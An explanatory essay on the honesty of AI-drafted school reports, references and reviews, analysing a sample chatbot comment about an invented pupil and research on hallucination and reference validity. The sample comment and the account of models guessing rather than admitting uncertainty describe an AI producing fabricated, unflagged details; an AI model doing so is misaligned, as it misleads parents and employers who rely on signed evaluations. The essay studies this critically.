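# Honesty and Evidence in AI-Written School Reports, References and Performance Reviews

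## What these evaluations are and how AI drafts them

A school report, a university reference and a yearly performance review are all *evaluations*, meaning written judgements of a real person that other people will rely on. The *subject* is the person described. The *evaluator* is the person who signs the text and is responsible for it, even if someone else or an AI drafted it. The *reader* is anyone who relies on it, such as a parent, an admissions officer, an employer or a court. Suppose a chatbot writes every word of a comment for the end-of-year report of Ella, an invented thirteen-year-old pupil, and her science teacher signs it. The comment is the evaluation, Ella is its subject, the teacher is the evaluator and Ella's parents are the readers.

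### Reports, references and reviews

Class teachers write most school reports, and parents read them. In England, headteachers must send parents a written report on their child's progress by the end of each summer term. The report must cover general progress, "brief particulars" of the child's achievements, attendance, any exam results and how to arrange a talk with a teacher, according to the government's guide for headteachers, *School reports on pupil performance* (2024). Younger pupils usually see the report at home, while school leavers past compulsory age receive theirs directly. *Making data work* (2018), the Teacher Workload Advisory Group's report to the English government, describes these duties as "relatively lean". The lengthy written reports that some schools produce go well beyond them. A school report rarely decides anything by itself, but it influences what parents do at home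 and what next year's teacher expects.

A reference goes to a stranger who has to choose between applicants. In the UK, a school writes one for each pupil who applies to university. The University of Portsmouth's *How to write a strong reference* tells teachers that it helps the university decide whether to offer a place and on what terms. UCAS, which handles these applications, asks for references that are "factual, specific, and concise", limits them to 4,000 characters and gives the referee a "no information to enter" box for the section on the applicant's suitability. Applicants can ask for a copy under the Data Protection Act.

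American practice is more secretive. On the Common App, an application form that many US colleges share, applicants state whether they waive their legal right to read their recommendations. According to Common App's *FERPA & your application* (2024), the waiver reassures colleges that the letters are candid, and some recommenders will write only for students who have signed it. Students who keep the right can use it only at the college where they enroll, according to Oregon State University's *Recommenders & FERPA*.

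Managers commonly write performance reviews once or twice a year. The employee normally reads the review, and so do senior managers and the personnel department, who use it when deciding on pay, promotion and dismissal. Many firms also collect self-reviews and reviews that staff write about their managers.

### How little the evaluator may know

American secondary teachers who teach several classes a day averaged about 21 pupils per class in 2020–21, according to the federal table *Average public school class size* from NCES. A teacher with five such classes would write about 105 comments, one for each pupil. For a quiet pupil, the teacher may have only a column of marks and one or two impressions by June.

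People who write references can know their subjects even less well. High-school counselors, who write many of the letters that US colleges receive, had between 195 and 224 students each in 2024–25, K-12 Dive reported. Across all grades the figure was 371, while the counselors' association, ASCA, recommends 250. A lecturer may have taught an applicant in one course with two hundred other students, and know little beyond the final mark.

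The number of people each manager oversees varies more. *Span of Control*, Harter's analysis for the polling company Gallup, found that the average American manager had 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 a year earlier. A minority of very large teams raises that average. The median manager has five or six people and presumably has plenty of evidence about each, but 13% of managers oversee 25 or more. Nearly all managers also have work of their own, which takes a median of 40% of their time.

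### From a note to a finished comment

Suppose that Ella's teacher has a hundred comments to finish by Friday. The teacher opens a general chatbot and asks for a report comment of about 100 words on a Year 8 science pupil (Year 8 is the English school year for ages 12 to 13). The request ends with a note of three items: grade B, quiet, hard-working. A few seconds later the chatbot might return this:

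> Ella has had a positive year in science and has achieved a pleasing grade B. She is a quiet, hard-working member of the class who listens carefully and approaches every task with care. Her practical work on chemical reactions was particularly strong, and she recorded her results accurately. Although she can be reluctant to speak in front of the class, she is always kind and supportive towards her lab partners. Her confidence has grown steadily since the autumn. To reach the next level, Ella should practise explaining her conclusions in full sentences and contribute at least once in each lesson.

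The program behind the chatbot is a language model, trained on an enormous quantity of text to estimate which word, or fragment of a word, is likely to come next. It starts from the prompt, the text the user has typed, and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. It picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the comment is complete. After "Her practical work on", "chemical reactions" is a likely continuation because comments on Year 8 science often go that way, while "medieval castles" is unlikely. Companies train chatbots further to follow instructions and to produce answers that people rate highly, but the text still comes out one fragment at a time. The prompt contained only Ella's name, year, subject and the three items, so the rest of the comment comes from the way people write about pupils in general.

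A statement is *grounded* if it rests on something observed or recorded about the subject. Ella's B is grounded because it is in the teacher's markbook. A *fabrication* is a statement of fact about the subject that nothing in the evaluator's evidence supports. That evidence includes everything the evaluator has, not just the note. The prompt didn't mention accurate recording, but the sentence about it is supported if the teacher remembers Ella's careful table of results from the chemistry practical. If the teacher remembers nothing of the kind, the sentence is a fabrication.

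*False specificity* is detail or exactness beyond what the evidence supports, even if the detail turns out to be true. The teacher may have a vague sense that Ella spoke up more towards the end of the year. "Steadily since the autumn" would still be false specificity, because it adds a starting date and a steady rate of improvement that this impression doesn't support.

### What the tools ask for

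Many teachers use a purpose-built tool instead of a general chatbot, but they often enter much the same information. *How do I use the Report Card Comments Generator?*, from the American textbook publisher HMH, describes a form with fields for the grade level, the pupil's name, where the pupil excels and where they could improve. Teachers can optionally upload samples of work. One of HMH's example entries is a single sentence about a boy who solves problems well in maths and joins in discussions.

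Teachmate (2026), whose customers have generated over 2 million reports, has a version for secondary teachers that covers a whole class at once. The teacher enters the year group, the subject, the content covered that term, whether to include targets and an approximate word count, then pastes in each pupil's strengths and areas for development. If Ella's teacher enters "chemical reactions" as content covered, the topic can appear in Ella's comment, where it would accurately describe what her class studied but give no evidence of how well she did. Teachmate can also imitate a teacher's style from three earlier comments, which makes the draft harder to tell from the teacher's own work. A separate tool drafts headteachers' comments from the finished reports, so a head's comment may be based on a teacher's comment that was itself drafted from a few words. One executive head with more than 300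 headteacher's comments to write praises the tool on the company's site.

The makers of these tools tell teachers to supply detail and check the result. MagicSchool advises on its *Report card comment generator* page that more context produces a more specific comment. Some teachers take a shortcut. *Report card comments*, a resource page for MagicSchool users, offers a bank of ready-made strengths to copy into the form, such as "Checks their work after each problem". A phrase from the bank still reports something if the teacher picks it with a particular child in mind, but if the teacher picks in a hurry, the tool will turn a stock phrase into a paragraph that sounds personal.

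Schools have kept banks of stock comments since long before language models existed. In Oracle's performance review software, a manager who rates a skill at level 3 can paste in the feedback suggested for that level, according to *How Writing Assistant Works with Performance Documents*. Two parents who compare their children's reports will spot a sentence from a comment bank, but they lose that clue when a language model words each comment afresh.

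Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families and schools, advises teachers in its assessment *AI Teacher Assistants* not to generate progress reports with these tools. It says such reports need information from many sources over a long period, while the tools work from limited information.

### An official comment for comparison

The New South Wales Department of Education, in Australia, publishes sample comments for teachers in *Report comments*. One describes a pupil called Renae, who has strong results in all her assessment tasks, including a project on natural disasters that "highlighted her ability to combine information from a variety of sources" and to support her findings with graphs and diagrams. Her next step is to use more precise, subject-specific vocabulary, which she could do by looking for words to improve while editing. Another sample records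 that a boy called Amir has not finished his workshop projects on time and links this to his difficulty in following detailed instructions.

Ella's comment follows most of the department's rules on form. It uses the third person, opens positively, matches her grade and ends with something to work on. A language model can do all of that from three items. The department also wants comments to rest on the evidence behind the pupil's grade, which writing skill can't supply.

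On the page, though, Ella's "practical work on chemical reactions" sounds as factual as Renae's project on natural disasters. A real teacher who wrote Renae's comment could produce the project as evidence. Ella's parents cannot tell from her comment that her teacher may have nothing similar to show them.

### Tools that draw on records

Other tools work from the pupil's records. Colleague AI's *Report card comments, in minutes* advertises a generator that draws on the teacher's gradebook, assignments and test results. The company contrasts a generic comment on a pupil called Maya, "a pleasure to have in class", with one based on her records, in which her fluency on multi-step word problems rises from 62% to 88%. The second comment gives a parent something to ask about, but the example is the company's own and doesn't show how often the tool is accurate. A figure taken straight from a gradebook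 can also be more precise than the evidence supports. The Teacher Workload Advisory Group warned that a short classroom test is rarely precise enough to measure a year's change in one pupil, and that asking teachers for up to 30 data points on each of 30 pupils yields "spurious precision". If Maya's two percentages came from two short quizzes, the 26-point rise is false specificity too.

The personnel-software company Lattice launched a comparable tool for performance reviews in July 2026. According to the company's announcement, *Introducing Evidence-based Review Drafts* (Sablon, 2026), managers had already been pasting job descriptions and old feedback into ChatGPT. The new tool drafts reviews from notes of one-to-one meetings, goals, colleagues' feedback, progress updates and earlier reviews, by default over the past six months. It shows the manager which records it used, and it cannot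 choose a rating.

When the records are thin, the tool can decline to draft. Lattice's help pages describe three levels of confidence. At the lowest, the box stays blank for the manager to fill. At the middle level, "Needs more context", the manager gets a brief draft and a strong recommendation to add to it or rewrite it. Sablon promises that the tool "won't invent performance that didn't happen", but offers no test results to support this. An employee whose manager never writes up their meetings will also have few records, however good their work is.

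The two sorts of tool are already becoming less distinct. Anthropic's *Lattice* page offers a connection that brings the same personnel records into Claude, a general chatbot. The evidence that went into a particular draft matters more than the sort of tool that wrote it.

### Terms for wording, accuracy and openness

Ella's comment describes her as "always kind and supportive", though nothing in the note suggested this. "Kind" and "supportive" are *communal* words, which describe warmth, helping and getting on with others. *Agentic* words describe leading, initiating and achieving, as in "Ella took charge of her group's experiment". Either sort may be accurate. The wording becomes *stereotyped language* when it varies with the subject's group rather than their conduct, for instance if drafts describe quiet girls as "kind" and equally quiet boys as "thoughtful and independent".

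A *name-swap test* can show that this has happened, which no single comment can. An experimenter changes only the name, pronoun or group in a prompt and compares the resulting texts. Here, the experimenter would send the same three items many times for "Ella" and many times for "Jack", then count how often the comments describe each as kind.

An evaluation's quality also depends on the conclusions its reader draws from it, and *validity* is the degree to which evidence supports those conclusions. Suppose next year's teacher moves Ella into an advanced practical group because her report calls her practical work "particularly strong". If nobody ever assessed that work, the teacher's conclusion has poor validity. *Predictive validity* is a narrower measure, the correlation between evaluations and later performance. A school could calculate it by comparing teachers' effort ratings for a whole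 year group with the same pupils' exam marks a year later. A correlation of 1 would mean that the marks rose in perfect step with the ratings, and 0 would mean no such relation. *Reliability* is how far independent evaluators of the same person agree. If two teachers share Ella's class and only one of them finds her hard-working, reliability is low, at least for her.

The last two terms concern what the evaluator tells other people. *Disclosure of tool use* means telling the subject or the reader that AI helped write the text. For example, a line under Ella's report might say, "I drafted this comment with an AI tool and checked it." Lucie Lindsay, a New Zealand deputy principal, argues in a piece for FLANZ, an association for flexible and distance learning, that parents trust a report to reflect the teacher's own view and that using AI without telling them could mislead them.

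*Disclosure of basis* means telling the reader what the evaluator observed, for how long, and what they inferred. Ella's teacher might write: "I have taught Ella for three hours a week since September. Her grade comes from two tests. I have not assessed her practical work separately." UCAS already requires a little of this from people who write references for applicants outside school. *Writing undergraduate references for independent applicants* requires them to describe their relationship with the applicant and suggests adding how long they have known the applicant.

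## Why a draft written from thin evidence goes wrong

Ella's comment is about 100 words long and was written from a three-item note. Information theory, the mathematical study of how much one thing reveals about another, shows that there is a limit to what her parents can learn from those words. The limit applies to every language model, however good, and helps explain fabrication, false specificity and stereotyped language.

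### A limit on what the draft can tell the reader

Let *S* stand for the facts about the subject that the evaluation should describe, which here means how Ella's year in science actually went. Let *N* stand for the notes, meaning everything about Ella that reaches the model, including her name. *D* is the draft. The model has no contact with Ella, so her year can affect the draft only through the notes:

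S → N → D

The arrows mean that the facts affect the draft only through the notes. If Ella had broken a beaker in every practical and her teacher had typed the same note, the chatbot would have had the same probability of producing any given draft.

The *mutual information* between the facts and the notes, written I(S; N), is the average amount by which learning the notes reduces uncertainty about the facts. The usual unit is the bit. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely, while zero bits means that the notes reveal nothing about the facts. I(S; D) is the same quantity for the facts and the draft. The *data-processing inequality* is the theorem that

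I(S; D) ≤ I(S; N)

The draft contains at most as much information about the subject as the notes do. This holds even though a chatbot chooses its words partly by chance. The draft contains as much information as the notes when it keeps everything in them that bears on the subject.

Suppose another Ella in the class next door is also quiet and hard-working and also got a B, but spilled her chemicals and lost her table of results. Her teacher types the same request. Either girl could receive the comment that praises accurate recording, and nobody could tell from the two comments which girl had been careful. A more advanced model would write better comments but wouldn't fix this, because the requests are identical and its training text contains nothing about either girl.

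### How one cause produces three faults

The draft's extra details come from what people usually write about similar pupils, and those that Ella's teacher can't support are fabrications.

False specificity arises because the model has to choose one of several possible details. Suppose 30% of Year 8 science comments mention chemical reactions, 20% mention electricity and the rest mention other topics. The model's probabilities may match those percentages closely, but the comment names a single topic and the parents never see the percentages. The model produces "since the autumn" in the same way, by choosing one of several likely phrases.

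A pupil's name can lead a model to use stereotyped language because it suggests the pupil's sex and sometimes their ethnicity or religion. If people have written "kind" more often about quiet girls than about quiet boys, a model that predicts text accurately will do the same. Researchers have measured such differences with name-swap tests. Even if the generalisation about girls were true on average, Ella's parents would take "kind" as something her teacher had noticed in Ella.

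### Ella's comment, sentence by sentence

The table goes through the comment in order, on the assumption that the teacher remembers nothing relevant beyond the note.

| Wording in the comment | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "a positive year", "pleasing" | Reasonably inferred | A B and steady effort usually make a good year, though perhaps not for a pupil who had an A last year |
| "grade B" | Supported | It is in the note |
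| "quiet, hard-working" | Supported | Both words are in the note |
| "listens carefully", "approaches every task with care" | Reasonably inferred but overstated | Hard-working pupils usually do both, but the note can't support "every" |
| Practical work on chemical reactions was "particularly strong" | Unsupported | The grade doesn't separate practical work from written work |
| "recorded her results accurately" | Unsupported | The note doesn't mention recording |
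| "reluctant to speak in front of the class" | Reasonably inferred | This is close to what "quiet" means |
| "always kind and supportive" towards lab partners | Unsupported | Quiet pupils can be unkind |
| Confidence "has grown steadily since the autumn" | Unsupported | The note contains nothing about change over time |
| Should practise explaining conclusions in full sentences | Unsupported | The advice assumes a weakness that the note doesn't mention |
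| Should "contribute at least once in each lesson" | Reasonably inferred | It suits a quiet pupil, although the number is arbitrary |

It's easy to miss that the advice is unsupported, because it doesn't look like a statement of fact. If Ella already explains her conclusions well, she may spend the next term practising something she can already do. The other four unsupported details are all favourable, so her parents have little reason to question them.

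Typical details are often true, which makes the problem look smaller than it is. Suppose each of the five unsupported details has a 70% chance of being true of Ella, independently of the others. The chance that all five are true is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the comment has about an 83% chance of containing at least one false detail. If all 100 of the teacher's comments had five such details, about 150 of the 500 details would be false, and about 83 families would receive at least one false detail.

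The 70% figure is only an illustration. If each detail were 90% likely to be true, all five would be true 59% of the time, and each would need to be about 98% likely for all five to be true 90% of the time. Treating the details as independent is also a simplification. A pupil who does strong practical work probably records results well too, so true details tend to appear in the same comments. At 70% per detail, this raises the chance of a completely accurate comment, up to a maximum of 70% if the five details were always all true or all false. The expected number of false details stays at 1.5 per comment.

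### What the argument allows

A draft can still include inferences. A teacher who knows what the tests covered can fairly write that a B shows a sound grasp of most of the year's work. The notes already imply this, but Ella's parents may not know what a B means in Year 8, so spelling it out can help them without adding any information about her. The inference should stay as general as the evidence. A B doesn't show that Ella is "particularly strong on chemical reactions".

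Connected records can raise the limit. If the tool also receives Ella's test papers and practical write-ups (*R*), the ceiling becomes I(S; N, R), the information that the notes and records provide together. This is never lower than I(S; N) and may be much higher. Earlier messages about Ella that a chatbot has kept also count as records. But records have errors of their own, and a short quiz provides limited evidence however a model describes it.

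The teacher can also add information after the draft arrives. If the teacher remembers Ella's muddled results table and deletes the sentence about accurate recording, the final comment draws on the teacher's memory of Ella as well as the note. The inequality limits the draft, but it limits the signed evaluation only if the teacher adds no information.

Nor does the inequality make fabrication inevitable. The chatbot could have written:

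> Ella earned a B in science this year. She is quiet in class and works hard. Next year she could try to share her ideas aloud more often.

This takes about 30 words and keeps everything in the note. The chatbot wrote more partly because the teacher asked for about 100 words, but it could still have sent the short version and asked for more detail.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a general explanation of why models guess. It defines a *hallucination* as a plausible falsehood that a model produces. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

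They trace such errors partly to *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Producing valid statements is at least as hard, they argue, as sorting valid statements from errors, and they prove a lower bound on a pretrained model's mistakes. In its simplest form, it is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the proportion of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv ("iiv" is short for "Is it valid?") is the proportion of statements the model's probabilities would misclassify in a test of half valid statements and half errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous answers. δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and pretraining tends to make δ small. The misclassification rate is high for facts that follow no pattern and don't appear in the training text, so errors about these facts must be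 common in the model's output too.

Birthdays fit this result well. There are 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so |V| / |E| is tiny. Whether Ella's practical work was strong is also missing from the training text, but this yes-or-no question has one wrong answer and two valid ones, so the fraction is 2 and the bound guarantees nothing. A guess about a pupil is much more likely to be right than a guess about a birthday, which makes it harder to catch.

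The second half of the explanation is that later training, and the tests developers use to compare models, reward guessing. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They compare the models to students who bluff in exams, and note that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn".

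They propose stating a confidence target in each question. With a target of 90%, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine and "I don't know" scores zero. Under ordinary scoring, including a detail about Ella that is 70% likely to be true would earn 0.7 points on average, compared with zero for leaving it out. Under the 90% target, including it would average 0.7 − (0.3 × 9), or −2 points. A model that maximised this score would leave out all five unsupported details.

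The theory has to be extended somewhat to cover evaluations. It mainly concerns single factual questions, and a biography counts as an error whether it contains one false sentence or ten. Kalai and colleagues also set aside errors that nobody can judge from the prompt and response alone. Many statements about Ella are of this kind, because only someone who was in the classroom can check them.

The gap is even wider in an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which treated generation without prompts. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a fact in that framework is any statement that belongs to the collection of documents the training text came from. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. By that standard, praise for someone's practical work could count as a fact if it were common in real school reports, regardless of what Ella did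 in the laboratory.

### Asking for more

A chatbot can also ask the teacher what Ella did in her practicals. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants the models behind ChatGPT to behave, gives a similar example in which a user asks for help with a Valentine's card to her husband but provides no details. In the recommended reply, the assistant asks which memories and qualities she would like to mention. The *Model Spec* marks a gushing, generic card as a violation.

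Under the same section, however, the model should usually try the task and tell the user what information would improve the result, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too unclear. For Ella, this would mean a draft with a line such as "I have guessed the details about practical work, so please check them." Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the equivalent document for the chatbot Claude, tells the model to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". The teacher's request isn't really ambiguous, because it is clear what the teacher wants, but the evidence is missing.

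In August 2026, OpenAI revised its rules to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, according to its *Model Release Notes*. These documents describe intended behaviour, which models may not match. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target, and Anthropic's constitution includes a similar warning about Claude.

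Answering questions also takes up the teacher's time. Three questions for each pupil would mean 300 answers by Friday, and a teacher who turned to the tool to save time might well switch to one without questions. Makers can still choose to leave a box blank when the records are thin, as Lattice does in its review tool.

### Who makes the claim

Honesty depends on who is making a claim as well as on whether it is true. In *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished between the person who utters the words, the author who composes them and the principal whose position they express. A minister who reads out a speechwriter's text is the principal, and voters rightly hold the minister to it. In Ella's case, the chatbot composed the text, but her teacher is the principal. Her parents take "her practical work was particularly strong" as the teacher's claim because the teacher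 signed the text.

Someone who signs an evaluation also vouches for more than someone who signs a speech. Parents assume that a science teacher saw the practical work, or at least some record of it, whereas voters don't assume that a minister personally counted the hospital beds. That knowledge of the work is much of the reason for asking the teacher at all.

Philosophers disagree about when a person may assert something. Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), argued that one should assert only what one knows. His best-known argument uses a lottery. If a friend tells you flatly that your one ticket in a very large lottery didn't win, you can object when you learn that the friend was relying on the odds and hadn't seen the result. The statement was almost certainly true, but the friend didn't know it was. An unsupported sentence about Ella has the same defect, because it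 rests on how pupils like her usually turn out, and it is much less likely to be true.

Jennifer Lackey's *Norms of Assertion* (2007) sets a different standard, under which a speaker must have a reasonable basis for believing a claim and must make the claim at least partly because of that basis. One of her examples is a schoolteacher who privately rejects evolution but teaches it because the evidence supports it, which Lackey considers proper. On this view, an evaluator may sign a statement that the records support despite a private hunch against it. But a manager who signs a draft without looking at the records does not meet the standard, even if the records support every line.

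In *Must We Know What We Say?* (2005), Matthew Weiner defended a more permissive rule, that an assertion need only be true to be proper. He relied partly on predictions, which people often make without knowing that they will come true. Of these views, his is the most lenient toward a lucky guess about Ella. Even so, her teacher took a chance with someone else's reputation and had no particular reason to expect the sentence to be true.

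### Is a true guess dishonest?

Suppose that Ella's confidence did grow steadily from the autumn, as the chatbot wrote, and that her form tutor could confirm it. Her science teacher never noticed, but left the sentence in the report. Ella's parents are now right about her confidence, but they wrongly believe that her science teacher watched it grow over the year. If they later ask what the teacher saw, the teacher will have nothing to tell them.

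This isn't an ordinary lie, because the teacher didn't believe the sentence was false. Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* describes it better. Frankfurt's liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, while the bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true so long as it serves a purpose. A teacher who signs 100 comments unread because the school needs 100 comments is bullshitting in this sense, even if every sentence turns out to be accurate. A teacher who reads the comment, honestly thinks "yes, that's Ella" and is wrong has instead been careless or mistaken.

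In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied Frankfurt's idea to the program itself, arguing that language models produce text without any concern for its truth. Research cited by Kalai and colleagues has found signals inside models that predict whether an answer is accurate, which is some evidence that the models are not completely disconnected from truth. These signals could not reveal what happened in Ella's practical, but they might help a tool mark a detail as a guess, and the teacher can still care whether the sentence is true.

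Teachers and parents both understand that "a pleasure to have in class" is a courtesy, so the phrase deceives nobody. But parents have no reason to treat a named topic or a change since the autumn as a formality, so the teacher can't defend those details by saying that nobody takes school reports entirely literally.

### What the model makers' rules cover

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) says the model shouldn't tell even white lies or create false impressions through selective emphasis or "technically true statements". These rules apply to *sincere assertions*, in which the model itself claims something is true, but not to *performative assertions*, which both speakers know don't directly express the model's views, such as a persuasive essay written on request.

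A report comment for a teacher to sign seems closer to the essay, but the "both speakers" who understand how it was written don't include Ella's parents. The constitution handles this through its rules on harm, under which the model shouldn't produce deceptive "artifacts" such as essays or summaries, or help others produce them. Askell and Carlsmith compare the model to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people.

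They also hold the model to a higher standard for things it does without instruction. Ella's teacher asked for 100 words and didn't ask for invented laboratory work, so the model has less excuse for the fabrication than if the teacher had asked for it.

OpenAI's rules lead to a similar result for a different reason. Under the October 2025 Spec, the model by default shouldn't mislead the user, the developer or third parties, either by making intentionally untrue statements or by withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. A plausible guess may not be intentionally untrue, but a chatbot that returns Ella's comment without saying which details it guessed withholds something her teacher needs to know.

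A user can override this rule, but only explicitly, so a teacher who typed "make up some details about her practical work" might get them. OpenAI adds that anyone who uses the output to mislead others may be breaking its usage policies, which it enforces mainly outside the conversation. In the Spec's fairness example, identical proofs by Mike and Maria must receive the same score. The example doesn't cover whether a comment may call Maria "kind" where Mike's calls him "independent".

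### Whether the evaluator alone is responsible

The makers of report-writing tools tell teachers to check the drafts, and ChatGPT carries a general notice that asks users to check important facts. Such advice reflects a simple view that only the person who signs a text is responsible for it. There are good reasons for this view. Ella's teacher knows what was in the note, can delete any sentence in seconds and is the only one involved who has met her. If teachers could blame the software, parents would have nobody to question about a false statement. The same rule has long applied to managers who sign letters that an assistant drafted.

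Critics of this view can point to the conditions in which people sign. Madeleine Clare Elish described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) how blame for an automated system's failures tends to fall on a nearby human who had little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A company that offers a form with two short boxes and returns a full paragraph can foresee that the paragraph will go beyond what the teacher typed. The school can also foresee that teachers will check very little if it allows them three minutes for each comment.

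Elish's cases, which include aircraft accidents, are only partly comparable. A pilot may have seconds to understand what an autopilot is doing, while a teacher has time to check six sentences against a three-item note, if the school allows it. The comparison is closer when a tool drafts from hundreds of records that the manager has never read, unless the tool shows which record supports each sentence.

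Holding one person more responsible for an error also doesn't have to make anyone else less responsible. Askell and Carlsmith make a related point about a locksmith who teaches a lockpicking class and a student who then breaks into a house. The student is more to blame, but both may have done wrong. The teacher can be fully answerable to Ella's parents for the sentence about practical work, while the company is answerable for a tool that generated it without evidence or a warning, and the school for a deadline that left no time to notice.

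## How much human references, reviews and school reports tell the reader

A teacher who writes Ella's comment without software can also guess, flatter and forget, so AI drafts should be compared with what people write unaided. Psychologists have studied how well human evaluations predict later performance and how much evaluators agree. Most of this research uses the ratings that accompany the text, or scores that researchers give it, because prose is hard to correlate with other measures.

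### What a validity coefficient means

Predictive validity is measured as a correlation, often called a *validity coefficient* and written *r*. Suppose a teacher rates five pupils' effort from 1 to 5, and the school compares the ratings with the pupils' exam marks a year later. The average rating is 3 and the average mark is 55.

| Pupil | Effort rating | Exam mark | Rating minus average | Mark minus average | Product |
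|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 55 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 | 60 | −1 | 5 | −5 |
| Cara | 3 | 45 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Dev | 4 | 50 | 1 | −5 | −5 |
| Ella | 5 | 65 | 2 | 10 | 20 |

The products add up to 10. To get the correlation, divide this by the square root of the sum of squared rating differences (10) times the sum of squared mark differences (250):

r = 10 / √(10 × 250) = 0.2

The correlation of 0.2 means that a straight-line prediction from the ratings would account for 4% of the variation in marks. In a large group where both measures follow a bell curve, the higher-rated of two randomly chosen pupils would get the better mark about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a correlation of 0.6, the figure would be about 70%.

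A coefficient is specific to a particular use of an evaluation. In his chapter *Validity* (1989), Samuel Messick applied validity to the actions people base on a score as well as the conclusions they draw from it. Michael Kane later turned this into a practical method, which he described in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). The evaluator or test-maker writes down each step from the observation to the decision and looks for evidence to support each one.

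The argument for moving Ella into the advanced practical group, for example, has roughly four steps: her science teacher judged her practicals correctly, those practicals were typical of her work, the skill will carry over to harder experiments, and pupils with that skill do better in the advanced group.

### What references predict

The main evidence on references comes from *A Meta‐analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions* (Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones, 2014), which pools the results of earlier studies. Letters generally correlated positively but weakly with college grades and, for graduate students, with grades, performance ratings, degree completion and research output. The paper gives separate results for medical students.

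Admissions officers already have grades and test scores, so they also need to know what a letter adds. Kuncel and colleagues found that letters add some information about who will finish a degree, which depends heavily on motivation and is hard to predict. The review *Rethinking Graduate Admissions* reports that, in their results, letters also slightly improved predictions of faculty members' ratings of students, but not of graduate grades. Spectrum Theory's newsletter essay *Get Rid of Recommendation Letters* puts the improvement in prediction at 1% for graduate grades and 6% for graduation. These figures are second-hand and come from a critic of letters, but they fit the general pattern.

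Standardised tests are also far from perfect predictors. According to *Rethinking Graduate Admissions*, the verbal and quantitative sections of the GRE, the usual American test for graduate applicants, correlate at 0.23 and 0.21 with graduate grades, and at only 0.14 and 0.17 with degree completion, so a letter could still improve the prediction. Letters correlate at just 0.14 and 0.08 with verbal and quantitative test scores, so they don't simply repeat the test results. These low correlations probably mean both that letters cover different qualities, such as persistence, and that they contain a lot of noise.

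The evidence is limited. *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014), a post on the psychology blog NeoAcademic, points out that no analysis by Kuncel and colleagues pooled more than 16 studies and that most pooled five or six. The studies also had to turn each letter into a number, whereas many committees read the whole file and form an impression. The post warns that a committee working this way could easily lose the small gain from letters. It recommends scoring each letter and using a formula to combine the score with grades and test results.

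*Restriction of range* makes low correlations harder to interpret. Researchers can usually follow only the applicants who got in, and nearly all of those had good references. *Predicting Trainee Therapists' Abilities with Letters of Recommendation Part 1* (Hoffman, Jarrard and colleagues, 2021) studied 45 trainees on a clinical master's course, each with three referees. Volunteer clients rated the trainees over four sessions of therapy. The referees' ratings bunched near the top of the scale and didn't predict the clients' ratings. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that letters might still help a course to reject unsuitable applicants, which a study of accepted trainees can't test. Restriction of range affects tests too. *Rethinking Graduate Admissions* describes an analysis in which correcting for it raised the GRE's combined correlation with graduate grades from 0.33 to 0.40.

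In a more encouraging result, Hall and colleagues (2017) found in *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* that students with better ratings from their referees later published more first-author papers, while faculty interview scores showed no such pattern. *Rethinking Graduate Admissions* criticises the study because its analysis sorted the 280 students into three groups by number of papers, which discards information, and reported no correlations.

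A larger study, *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022), analysed 6,320 applications to a leading American economics PhD programme from 2013 to 2019. Bai and colleagues combined the referees' ratings with the length and wording of their letters into one score, and the GRE results into another. For the earlier applicants, they could also see who became an assistant professor five or six years later. The referees' score, unlike the GRE score, still predicted a job at a top-ten department after they accounted for the rank of each person's PhD programme.

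The departments that hired these economists never saw the original references, so the letters couldn't have directly influenced those hiring decisions. But only 52 of 2,456 people got such a job, and well-connected applicants may get both warm references and good offers. Even so, references contain a modest amount of information, at least when academics are describing future academics.

Researchers have had less success finding which parts of a letter predict later performance. At one medical school, *What aspects of letters of recommendation predict performance in medical school?* (2014) linked membership of an honour society to two features: a statement that the applicant was "the best" among their peers, and a letter from an employer or supervisor. Comments that weren't positive were more common for students who finished at the bottom of the class. Few other features predicted performance,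 and a search through many features will usually turn up some apparent predictors by chance.

### Whether a letter describes the applicant or the writer

In *Letters of recommendation*, Baxter, Brock and colleagues (1981) examined 80 letters about 40 graduate school applicants. They called the descriptions "nondiscriminative, nonconsensual, and nondifferentiating". In other words, letters about different people sounded alike, writers didn't agree about the same person, and a letter that praised one quality tended to praise the others.

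Personnel psychologists usually also credit the same study with finding that two letters by one referee about different applicants agreed more than two letters by different referees about one applicant. Acuity Insights' *Reference letters in academic admissions* repeats this result without naming its source. Acuity Insights sells an admissions test that competes with reference letters, so it has a reason to stress the result, and the study's sample of 80 letters is small. If the result is right, a reader who sees "exceptionally thoughtful" learns at least as much about the referee's habits as about the applicant.

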